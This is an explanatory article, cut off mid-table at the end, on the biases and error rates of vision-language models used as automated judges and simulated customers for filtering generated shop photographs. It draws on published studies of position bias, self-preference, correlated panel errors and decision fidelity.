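GPT-5's result is hard to interpret. It scored each image separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures, so many of its failures may be ties. The annotators saw both images side by side, which makes the difference easier to spot. There is clearer evidence of a real preference for the wrong image in CLIPScore, an older measure of how well an image matches a text. Its scores are fine-grained and hardly ever tie, yet it scored the wrong image higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

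A shop's filter with this bias would accept an ordinary-looking chair with a fault and reject an accurate photograph of an odd one. It could therefore remove good photographs in an unusual style.

Roy and colleagues used VLMs to filter their own images. Two VLMs scored each image from 1 to 10 against its description, and an image needed at least 8 from both. To check this filter, one trained person scored 900 images, half of which the filter had accepted. The person and the filter disagreed on 14% of the images, from 11% for animals to 18% for people. The published rates imply that the person rejected about 54 of the 450 images the filter had accepted (12%) and accepted about 73 of the 450 it had rejected (16%). The published breakdown is by subject, so it doesn't show whether the filter was more lenient with typical images.

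To test for this bias, a shop should calculate the filter's false-accept rate and sensitivity separately for typical and unusual products. If faulty typical chairs pass more often than equally faulty unusual ones, the filter has the bias. Asking about a specific detail ("How many legs does the cabinet have?") at least lets someone catch a wrong count by checking the answer against the product record.

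Training can also reduce the bias. After Roy and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 of their pairs, it passed 91% to 98% of the tests. However, the correct image in every training pair was the less typical one, so the model may partly have learned to prefer unusual subjects. It also did well on a separate test of matching images to captions, which suggests it learned something more general too. A shop that trains its own judge should include pairs in which the typical image is correct.

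### Position and label effects

When a model chooses among several items, its answer can depend on an item's position or the letter that marks it. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) introduces ShelfSight, a test designed to separate these influences. A VLM sees a shelf with 12 products marked A to L and names the letter of the one it would choose. If it picks the product marked A at the top left, the choice may be due to the product, its position or its letter.

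The researchers rearranged each shelf 12 times so that every product stood in every position exactly once. They also assigned the letters in reading order, in reverse or at random. With enough answers, they could fit a model in which each influence has its own term:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(α + γ + δ)

Here α depends only on the letter, γ only on the position and δ only on the product. All three commercial VLMs favoured the letter A. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with an average letter in the same position. On a shelf of 12 equally attractive products, a factor of 8.8 would give the product marked A about 44% of the choices instead of 8%. When the labels ran from M to X, the letter M gained far less, so most of the effect comes from the letter A itself rather than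 from being the first label.

The VLMs also favoured the top shelf, with odds of choosing a product 1.9 to 3.3 times as high there as on the bottom shelf. For people choosing from photographs of shelves, the ratio is about 1.1. When the researchers turned the picture upside down, Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the original bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. These two models' preference therefore followed position in the image, unlike a shopper's preference for products at eye level.

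Kim and colleagues remove both effects by subtracting the estimated α and γ from each option's log-probability. They tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash on photographs of real shelves. When the products were painted over, so that only letter and position could guide the choice, the model chose the first letter 45.3% of the time. The correction reduced this to 13.9%; an even spread would give 9.0%. With the products visible, the correction reduced the share from 37.3% to 10.0%.

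These effects matter most when the choice is close. When the prompt stated a need that only one product met, the three VLMs chose that product on 90% to 96% of shelves, wherever it stood.

Comparisons of two images have the same problem. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked VLMs which of two pictures showed a robot closer to finishing its task. They tested every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the second picture half the time. Ovis2, which has 16 billion parameters, chose it 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. Its accuracy was 48% to 59%, while always choosing the second picture would have scored 49.5%. Qwen3-VL chose the second picture 40% to 56% of the time, but it was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

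The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only consistent answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, did this for pairs of generated 3D objects and found that about 26% of the verdicts changed with the order. The discarded pairs tend to be the close ones, so any agreement figure calculated afterwards describes an easier set. Stronger models reduce the effect but don't remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested language models on text and found that reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts of a very small model and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7.

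### A lean towards yes or no

A filter that judges one photograph at a time has no first or second item to favour. But it can make the same kind of error on an accept/reject question, when something other than the photograph biases it towards YES or NO.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured this tendency to agree with questionnaires in which some statements describe a trait and others describe its opposite. Someone who agrees that they are outgoing should disagree that they are reserved. On a five-point scale, people answered the two kinds of statement consistently on average, while language models agreed too much with both, by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for GPT-3.5. Training that rewards models for pleasing users is a plausible cause.

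A strong bias towards accepting can make a filter nearly useless. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. With a sensitivity of 96% and a false-accept rate of 75%, the shop's filter would keep 288 of 300 good photographs and 525 of 700 bad ones. Its precision would be 35%, hardly better than the 30% with no filter.

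The wording of the question determines which mistakes a bias towards YES or NO produces. A bias towards YES causes false accepts when the question is "Is this photograph acceptable?" and false rejects when it is "Is any part missing?" The shop can test for this bias by asking of each photograph both whether it is acceptable and whether it should be rejected. Suppose the simulated customer answers YES to "Is this acceptable?" for 410 of 1,000 photographs and YES to "Should this be rejected?" for 690. That makes 1,100 YES answers, so it contradicted itself by answering YES to both questions for at least 100 photographs.

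Correcting a lean moves the threshold but doesn't make the judge better at telling good photographs from bad ones. Suppose a lean triples the odds of YES for every photograph, and the good photographs are all equally easy to judge, as are the bad ones. Removing the lean would then lower the false-accept rate from 20% to 8%, but it would also lower the sensitivity from 90% to 75%. If the model reports probabilities, the shop can choose the threshold directly on labelled photographs. These should be real photographs, because Kim and colleagues found that letter and position effects on blank packs differed from those on packs with pictures.

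When several models judge each item, a *minority veto* rejects an item even if only a few models object. In *Beyond Consensus*, the veto worked better than a majority vote, but not well, because the individual models caught too few invalid items. A statistical correction based on a small set of human labels estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points, about half the error of the best voting rule. Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, it corrects only the overall share, not the judgments of individual items.

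### Preference for related models

A judge may favour the output of its own model or a related one, perhaps partly because that output is familiar. Earlier research reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that language models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

A judge can favour a model that is related to it only through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured a model trained on generated data when the judge and the data's generator were the same model, when one derived from the other, and when both belonged to the same family. This could affect a shop that filters training data with one company's VLM and later evaluates the trained model with a VLM from the same company.

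Studies disagree on the size and direction of this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that take images and found some self-preference in all of them, though little in GPT-4o. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* detected no preference for a model's own text. It also cites a study in which 20 judges compared pairs of outputs of equal quality; eight favoured their own output and nine disfavoured it.

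Much of the disagreement probably arises because favouritism is hard to separate from two other explanations. The model's output may be better, or the judge may be lenient with everyone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) accounts for both by comparing the judge's choices with those of people and unrelated judges. If a judge chooses its own family's output 10 percentage points more often than people do, and unrelated judges choose the same output 8 points more often than people do, only the remaining 2 points count as self-preference.

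To tell whether a VLM judge favours pictures made by its own model, we also need to know how strict it is with other pictures. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six programs to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to photographs taken from a car. Three VLMs then accepted or rejected the results. The Gemini judge accepted 65% of the rain pictures made with Gemini, compared with an average of 87% across all three judges. Ruck and colleagues suggest that the judge is, if anything, self-critical. But their averages imply that its acceptance rate was about 33 percentage points below that of the other two judges on these pictures, and about 30 points below on all edited pictures. It was strict with every program, so the figures show neither favouritism nor self-criticism.

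All the other studies here concern text, and a VLM that judges photographs normally didn't generate them. The closest evidence about images comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased*. GPT models counted parts as accurately in pictures made by GPT-4o as in other pictures, and models from other companies made the same mistakes. A shop should still test a VLM from another company on a few hundred labelled photographs. If both VLMs accept the same bad photographs, they share the errors, and switching companies won't fix them.

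### Panels of models

If one model makes systematic mistakes, the shop could ask several and take a vote, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 text items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

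Mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same items are *correlated errors*. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges is worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, ρ was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

Other studies found similar values. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family helps more than adding a new prompt. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, panels of only Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, which makes three judges worth barely more than one. *Agreement Overstates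 Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

The table shows what this could mean for the shop's 700 bad photographs, of which each model accepts 20%. In the last column, all the models accept the same 56 bad photographs, and their other mistakes are independent. This makes ρ about 0.35, close to the value in *SynthAVE*.

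| Models voting | False accepts if mistakes are independent | False accepts if 56 photographs deceive every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 73 | 86 |
| 9 | 14 | 58 |

Three models are clearly better than one, and the *SynthAVE* panel also outperformed each of its members. But the number of false accepts never falls below 56, even if a photograph is kept only when all the models accept it. With three models, that rule would also discard up to 27% of the good photographs.

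Agreement among judges on a panel is also a poor substitute for checking their decisions against people's. The three judges in the study by Ruck and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.69 between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. Gemini accepted 99.4% of real photographs of bad weather and darkness but only 43.8% of the edited ones, while the other two accepted 72% to 76% of the edited ones. Gemini may have detected flaws that the others missed, or it may have rejected acceptable edits. Its acceptance rates for real and edited photographs aren't directly comparable, because the edited ones also had to preserve the original scene.

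Without human labels, the study can't show which judge was right, and a majority vote gives the verdict of the two lenient ones. The panel was more useful for ranking the editing programs, because the four best stayed in the same order whichever judges the researchers included.

Higher agreement between VLMs doesn't show that their judgments are correct. The two VLMs that Asaria and colleagues used agreed on 83% of pairs, a kappa of 0.66, which the researchers describe as consistency between models, not validated agreement with people. Some pairs consisted of a 3D object and a copy with part of its surface deleted. For objects from one generator, the judge preferred the intact version only 40% of the time, no better than chance, yet the two VLMs agreed with each other on 82% of these pairs. The damage was barely visible in the small images the VLMs received, so their agreement must have come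 from something else in those images.

The 91% agreement between two models in *From Procedures to Permissions* has the same limit. It is the only validation the paper reports for its filter, and it does not include human judgments. The filter kept 65% of all records. If both models accept at that rate, the kappa is about 0.80, but both may still overlook faults that a person would notice.

When Roy and colleagues checked their image filter, the two VLMs' scores correlated at 0.88 with each other, but their average correlated at 0.72 with one person's scores. Some of the difference may come from that person's inconsistency, but a developer who saw only the first figure would have overestimated how well the filter matched human judgement.

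A shop that uses a panel of models should therefore have people label a random sample of the photographs that every model accepted. These decisions look the safest, but they include mistakes that all the models made, which a vote among those models cannot correct.

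## Whether simulated customers decide as real customers do

A filter can match its human reference labels and still misjudge customers, because annotators often have to guess what customers would do. They had to do this for Zhao and colleagues' simulated advertisement clicks. Premise 2 of the argument for substitution, that the model has learned what customers accept, can be tested only against real customers' decisions. The best evidence so far comes from shopping records, product surveys and sales conversations. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to the shop's filter, because none of it concerns generated photographs.

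### Matching the average and matching the individual case

*Decision fidelity* is how closely a simulated customer's decisions match those of real customers in the same situation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) introduced the term to distinguish this from sounding like a customer, since a model can sound convincing and still buy something the real customer would have refused.

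A simulation can also get the average right while misjudging many individual customers. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would buy the chipped mug at half price. A simulation that picks 60 of the 100 at random as buyers has the right total, but on average it is right about only 52 of the customers. Chen therefore requires a *conditional match*, which means the simulated decisions must resemble the real ones among customers who eventually bought and, separately, among those who didn't.

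To filter its photographs, the shop needs to know which ones customers would refuse, but it doesn't need to predict each customer's decision. If the simulated customer accepted 300 of the 1,000 photographs at random, it would match the annotators' acceptance rate, but only about 90 of the accepted photographs would be good.

### Simulated households

Kim and colleagues, whose ShelfSight test measured the effects of letters and positions, also compared simulated purchases with real ones. Their main source was The Complete Journey, a public dataset of American households' grocery shopping. For two panels of 150 households, they wrote a description of each household from its purchases in weeks 1 to 39, had a VLM shop as that household, and compared the result with what the household bought in weeks 40 to 53.

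The simulated shop sold 240 products in 30 categories. Before each trip, a program listed the categories the household probably needed, based on how often it had bought each one, and added its usual brands. The VLM received a map of the shop and pictures of the shelves. It could follow the list, drop categories or add others.

To score a basket, the researchers took each category in it and found the share of the household's later trips that included that category. The average of these shares is the *hit rate*. If a household bought milk on 60% of its later trips and batteries on 5%, a basket of milk and batteries scores 0.325. The table also shows how far the overall mix of categories was from the real mix, with 0 meaning the two were identical.

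| Source of the basket | Hit rate | Distance from the real mix |
|---|---|---|
| VLM shopper | 0.291 | 0.011 |
| An earlier real trip by the same household | 0.288 | 0.009 |
| The household's purchase rates, without a language model | 0.307 | 0.009 |
| A shopper following fixed rules | 0.263 | 0.037 |

The VLM shopper predicted later purchases as well as one of the household's own earlier trips did. That is a modest standard, because a single trip reflects what the household happened to need that week. The plain list of purchase rates scored higher than the VLM, so the accuracy came from the household's records, and the VLM's decisions added nothing. The hit rate also favors habitual purchases, so a basket of only the household's most frequent purchases would score higher than a realistic one. The VLM's trips were, however, more realistic than those built from the list, in that a classifier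 was less accurate at telling them from real trips.

The VLM's own knowledge is easier to see when it has less data to copy. In another version of the test, Kim and colleagues withheld the household's records and gave the VLM only the average purchase rates for its age group and a written description of the household's income, children, size and marital status. They then calculated how far each demographic group's share of each category departed from the average, and correlated the simulated departures with the real ones.

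The VLM's correlation was 0.30 in one panel and 0.25 in the other. A standard ridge regression trained on 383 other households reached only 0.13, and the age-group rates alone reached 0.16. The VLM evidently used information, perhaps about groups such as low-income families with children, that the regression could not learn from so few households. But the households' own earlier trips reached 0.52, so the VLM achieved only about half the correlation available from real records.

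The VLM reproduced some fairly specific differences between households. Store brands' share was 1.16 times as high among low-income households as among high-income ones, and the simulated ratio was 1.10 to 1.12. When the VLM added a category that wasn't on the list, the household later bought it at a rate of 0.166, compared with 0.136 for categories equally popular overall.

Results from other countries were mixed. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from the shop bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the ratio among simulated customers was 1.30. In Russia, the VLM reproduced the differences in alcohol purchases by age and gender, with a correlation of 0.56. But for the retailer's own brands, the correlation was −0.81, so the groups with the highest simulated share tended to have the lowest real share.

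A fixed rule makes part of the decision to buy. As the simulated shopper walks past a shelf, the VLM names the product the shopper would notice first and rates the shopper's interest in it from 0 to 10. A formula then determines whether the shopper buys it:

probability of purchase = 0.5 × (interest / 10) × h

Here h depends on shelf height and falls from 1.00 at eye level to 0.55 at the bottom. For a product at eye level, an interest of 8 gives a 40% chance of a purchase, and an interest of 10 gives 50%. Even if the VLM's interest ratings are far too high, the formula still makes shoppers reject at least half of the products they notice, on average. Each simulated trip also took its number of items from a real trip in the records. The test therefore shows how well simulated shoppers fill a basket of a given size, but gives little evidence about whether they would refuse to buy.

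Two of the three authors work for the company Intellicia, and the third created TwinStore, the simulated shop used in the tests. The purchase datasets are public, so researchers without a stake in the method can repeat the comparison.

### Stated intentions to buy

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys about proposed personal-care products. Each of the 9,300 American respondents had seen a slide with a description of a product, and often a picture, and rated how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5. The researchers showed the same slides to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and told the models to answer as a person with a given age, income and so on.

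When the researchers asked the models for a number, they typically answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers then let the models reply in a sentence or two and converted each reply into a rating. To do this, they used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the reply was to each of five reference statements, from a clear refusal to a clear intention to buy. All statements about buying something resemble one another, so the researchers subtracted the lowest of the five similarities from each and scaled the results to add up to 100%.

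Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest, 0.50, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%. The reply then counts as a mixture of ratings with an average of 4.0.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o. In the middle column, 1 would mean that the simulated and human ratings were distributed identically.

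| How the model answered | Similarity of the distributions | Share of the attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| In text, which the model then converted to a number | 0.72 | 85% |
| In text, compared with reference statements | 0.88 | 90% |

The last column concerns the ranking of the products. Their average ratings were so close together that two random halves of the human participants would have ranked them somewhat differently. Maier and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between simulated and human averages by the correlation between two human halves. A result of 90% means that the simulated customers predicted the human averages nearly as well as another group of people would have, not that 90% of their answers were right.

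Free text probably worked better because a reaction is rarely a whole number. Someone who would probably buy a product and finds the price tolerable is between 4 and 5, and converting the text to a score preserves that uncertainty. A model that has to give one number tends to choose the middle of the scale. Its occasional 2s and 4s still ranked the products fairly well, so the model had information that the answer format hid. A YES or NO answer is even coarser. The shop could instead ask for a short reaction, convert it to a score and choose the threshold on labelled photographs, though Maier and colleagues didn't test accept/reject decisions.

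When the researchers left out the demographic details in another run, the similarity between Gemini's ratings and the human distribution rose to 0.91, and its average rating was 4.0, the same as the human average. But the share of the attainable correlation fell from 92% to 50%. Without a description of the person, the model rated nearly every product close to the human average and was much worse at predicting which products people liked more. A shop that checked only its filter's acceptance rate would therefore have preferred the version that ranked products less accurately.

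The result is limited because the surveys record what people said they would buy, not what they bought. The researchers, who work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on others. They suspect that it worked because the models were trained on many online discussions of such products. The surveys are also a weak test of a filter, because the average ratings of all the products were close to 4 and the surveys included hardly any product that most people would refuse.

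### Missing refusals

Chen's study does contain refusals. It uses 2,790 text conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations and didn't pay in the other 1,997.

Chen stopped each conversation at three points, roughly 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through. At each point, Claude was given the real conversation so far and a short profile of the family, and wrote the parent's next message. A model then sorted the parent's real next message and the simulated one each into one of five stages: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Both messages follow the same conversation, so earlier differences in the conversation can't explain a difference between them.

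The main test covered 374 conversations, about half of them with customers who eventually paid.

| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The model replaced about half of the non-buyers' refusals with interest or hesitation, though it didn't invent purchases. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?"

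Chen also numbered the stages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). On this scale, simulated non-buyers were on average 0.40 points closer to a purchase than real ones, and simulated buyers were 0.09 points closer. The gap between the two groups was about as large when DeepSeek played the customers and when it labelled the messages.

The size of the error depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones were considering the offer. After a neutral question, the two figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who measured the model's overestimate in one situation couldn't correct the results in another by subtracting the same amount.

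To let the model lose interest, Chen added an instruction that parents can be cold, impatient or silent and shouldn't feign interest out of politeness. The error for non-buyers fell from 0.40 to 0.10, but buyers were now rated 0.19 too far from a purchase. The gap between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the model learned to act uninterested but didn't learn which parents should be uninterested.

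The result does not fully support this conclusion, because the model is not shown how the conversation ended. Two parents might have had identical conversations so far, with one about to write "busy" and leave and the other about to ask the price and pay. A perfect forecaster would predict each reply half the time for both parents, and so would seem too keen for the one who leaves and too reluctant for the one who pays. Any forecaster that sees only the conversation so far will show some gap of this kind between buyers and non-buyers.

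A perfect forecaster's errors would, however, average zero across all customers. In the full dataset, 72% of conversations ended without payment. When the results are weighted to match that share, the original simulated customers were still about 0.31 too close to a purchase on average, so they were too willing to buy. With the added instruction, the average error was about 0.02. The instruction may therefore have fixed more than Chen acknowledges, and part of the remaining gap may come from information that was available to the parents but not to the model.

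The study is also limited to text conversations on one platform, where parents negotiate for their children and often refuse indirectly. Models labelled all the messages, and no one has yet checked those labels against human ones. A model that labels curt messages as resistance would exaggerate the effect. On the other hand, every comparison starts from a message the customer sent, so the test leaves out customers who stopped replying and may understate how many refusals are missing.

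Simulated customers are sometimes less willing to spend than real ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's estimates of the value of extra storage and memory were 64% to 90% of what people would pay.

### Noticing what customers don't notice

A model can also differ from real customers by being better at a task. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers whether short social media posts were written by a person or by AI. Each post came with hints from a language model about what to look for. Over 21,263 decisions, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely above chance. When Qwen 3.6 took the participants' place for the same number of decisions, it was right 76.4% of the time.

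Qwen's decisions were also much more consistent than people's. Always predicting the most common answer for each post and hint would match 95.3% of Qwen's decisions but only 72.9% of people's. Shu and colleagues describe Qwen as acting as a human participant, but in the prompt they print, they only ask for a decision and never mention an ordinary reader. The result therefore shows how a model decides in a person's place, but it doesn't show whether a role prompt could make the model answer less expertly.

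The difference made Qwen's simulated decisions less useful than human ones for training. The researchers trained a model to write hints that lead to correct decisions, using either human or simulated decisions to predict what a reader would conclude. In a new experiment, people were right 63.7% of the time with hints based on human decisions and 55.1% of the time with hints based on simulated ones.

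A simulated customer could reject a photograph because a shadow falls at a slightly wrong angle, even though no shopper would notice. If the filter is meant to predict customers' decisions, this is a false reject, and a more capable VLM could produce more of them.

A model can also recognise a feature of an image without reacting to it as people do. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated six published experiments on how images influence consumers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as the participants. In one of the original experiments, people expected a product to be more comfortable when its logo was round rather than angular. The models passed every check that they had recognised the relevant feature, such as the logo's shape. Yet none of the four combinations of model and input format reproduced more than two of the six human effects, and in one case a model rated the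 product with the angular logo as significantly more comfortable.

Describing the original theory or results in the prompt moved the models' average answers towards people's, but the models' answers still varied less than half as much as people's did. Tsai and Lai used only small models from one company, and larger ones might do better. Each human result comes from a single study, and some might not replicate. But the studies are well known and may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the results easier to reproduce and makes the failures more serious.

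There is little evidence about whether a model can predict one person's taste in images. Choi and colleagues built simulated versions of 27 people from their life stories and stated preferences. Each person and their simulated counterpart then ranked the same few images. The rankings correlated at only 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few people. The system had generated each person's images to suit that person's preferences, so the images may have been hard to rank.

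### When simulated answers count as evidence about people

All these studies compare a model with people in one setting, and a developer then has to decide what the comparison shows about another. Many researchers who study human behaviour face the same question, because they show that a model resembles people in some cases and then use it alone in related ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that even a close resemblance in the first cases can't rule out systematic errors in the new ones.

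A model's answers can replace people's without correction only if two conditions hold. First, the model must not have seen the test cases in training, because its success on them may then come from memory. Memory is unlikely to explain Maier and colleagues' results, since their surveys came from a company's own files. Second, the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

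Suppose the shop wants to know whether customers prefer photographs with a plain background or with a furnished room. Customers accept half of each kind, and the simulated customer makes the same decision as they do on 90% of each. But it errs only by accepting furnished rooms that customers reject and rejecting plain backgrounds that they accept. It therefore accepts 60% of the furnished rooms and 40% of the plain backgrounds, a difference of 20 percentage points, although customers have no preference. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

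Models also tend to show effects that people don't. Hullman and colleagues review a comparison covering 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people, so judging them by the 81% alone would lead to far too much trust.

To confirm a result, researchers can instead correct the model's answers with a sample of human ones, as prediction-powered inference does, but so far this has saved few human participants. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more people, a gain of about 13%. The gain was up to 14% in another study. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains for labelling text and images than for predicting behaviour, because people agree more about labels. The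 method would therefore probably help a shop more with finding image errors, such as a floating cabinet, than with predicting what sells.

Hullman and colleagues see more use for simulated answers in exploratory research, where a model helps researchers choose which ideas to test on people. For example, a shop could have the simulated customer pick ten photographs and then measure how real visitors respond to them. This test can't reveal false rejects, because visitors never see the photographs that the simulated customer rejected.

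### What this means for a filter that has to reject

The results of the household tests and the sales conversations seem to conflict, but the simulated customers had different information and faced different decisions. Kim and colleagues' shoppers had 39 weeks of a household's purchase history and chose products for a trip that was going to happen anyway. Chen's customers had a few facts about a family and the conversation so far, and they could turn down the whole offer.

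A filter with a one-line customer prompt resembles Chen's set-up because it has almost no information about the customer and is useful only when it rejects a photograph. Suppose the simulated customer still accepts 270 of the 300 good photographs but rejects only half of the bad ones. It then keeps 350 bad photographs, and the precision of the kept set falls from 66% to 44%. Replying in a sales chat is a different task from judging a photograph, so the shop's false-accept rate can't be predicted from Chen's figures, but those figures are a reason to measure it before trusting an acceptance.

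More detailed prompts may restore some refusals. Kim and colleagues showed three VLMs shelves with price tags and asked each to choose as a shopper. The models could identify the product with a given price on at least 99% of shelves, yet price had no measurable effect on what they chose. When the prompt described a shopper on a tight budget, a 1% higher price made a product about 2.3% to 5.6% less likely to be chosen, depending on the model, compared with an average of about 2.6% in published studies of brand sales. A model told only to be a customer may therefore see that the chipped mug costs as much as a perfect one and accept it anyway. The shop's prompt can include the price, the occasion and the reasons customers gave for past returns. Chen's experiment is a reason to check afterwards that the model hasn't become stricter about everything.

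The favourable evidence supports using a simulated customer to compare photographs more than it supports using one to reject them. Filling a basket and ranking product ideas both depend on relative preference, which is all a shop needs to know to choose the better of two accurate photographs. Even this use is an extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues' shoppers chose between products, not pictures of the same product.

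With enough visitors, the shop can test the simulated customer's rejections directly. For each of several products, it picks one photograph that the simulated customer accepted and one that it rejected, after people have checked that both show the product accurately. The shop shows each visitor one of the two at random, with the same price. If 3% of visitors buy after seeing an accepted photograph and 2% after seeing a rejected one, the shop needs about 3,800 visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If sales and returns are practically the same in both groups, the simulated customer has been rejecting photographs that sell just as well. This result applies only to the groups as a whole, because testing any single photograph would require thousands of visitors for that photograph alone.

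## What happens when items are selected or trained to pass the filter

The shop measured its filter's error rates on photographs that the generator made without regard to the filter. Those rates may no longer hold once a program searches for photographs that pass. The program can retry without feedback, edit a photograph using the judge's comments, or train the generator on photographs the judge accepted.

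### Retrying until one passes

Suppose a program generates photographs of one product until the simulated customer accepts one. Each attempt produces a good photograph that passes with probability πs and a bad one that passes with probability (1 − π)f. Together these make up the acceptance rate, a. If nothing passes, the program starts again, so the probability that it finally delivers a good photograph is a sum over all attempts:

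πs + (1 − a)πs + (1 − a)²πs + … = πs / a

This is the filter's precision when each photograph gets one chance. Retries don't change it, but they ensure that the program delivers something, after 1/a attempts on average.

Suppose the generator gets a glass teapot right only 2% of the time. Then 1.8% of attempts produce a good photograph that passes the filter, and 19.6% produce a bad one that passes. The program delivers a photograph after about five attempts, and that photograph has about an 8% chance of being good.

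Precision stays the same for each type of product but can fall for the catalogue as a whole, because retries add products that the generator draws badly. Suppose the shop has 1,000 products. For half of them, 58% of attempts are good, and 2% are for the other half, so the average is 30%, as in the running example.

| Attempts allowed per product | Photographs delivered | Good photographs | Precision |
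|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 270 | 66% |
| 3 | 727 | 426 | 59% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 473 | 47% |

A cap of three attempts leaves 273 products without a photograph, and 243 of them are hard ones. The number of attempts also helps identify photographs that may have passed wrongly. Of the photographs that pass on the first attempt, 66% are good, compared with only 20% of those that pass on the fifth, because most of the easy products have already passed by then.

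The program must also report a failure when it reaches the cap on retries. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates furnished rooms for training robots. It checks each 3D object with a VLM, among other tests, and replaces failures up to a fixed number of times. If they all fail, it reports to the requesting agent that no object is available. If a program instead delivers the best of the rejected items, the cap saves computing time but doesn't keep bad items out.

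A cap on attempts doesn't help when the simulated customer misses a fault that the generator keeps producing. Suppose the generator nearly always gives the teapot a second spout, and the simulated customer accepts 90% of those pictures. A picture then usually passes on the first attempt, but only 2% of the accepted pictures are good. The shop can find such cases only by having people label accepted pictures separately for each type of product.

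A program can make many attempts and keep the one with the highest score, instead of stopping at the first acceptance. This works only if the judge scores good attempts above bad ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was right to within 1% in 20% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right in 60% of cases, but the candidate the model rated most probable was right in only 19%.

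### Editing with the judge's comments

A judge that explains its rejections makes the search far more efficient. *ImageRSI* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a second attempt on 431 difficult image requests. A VLM judged the first image, and if it rejected that image, the system made one more. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether the delivered image met every item on a checklist.

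| Second attempt | Requests fully met |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
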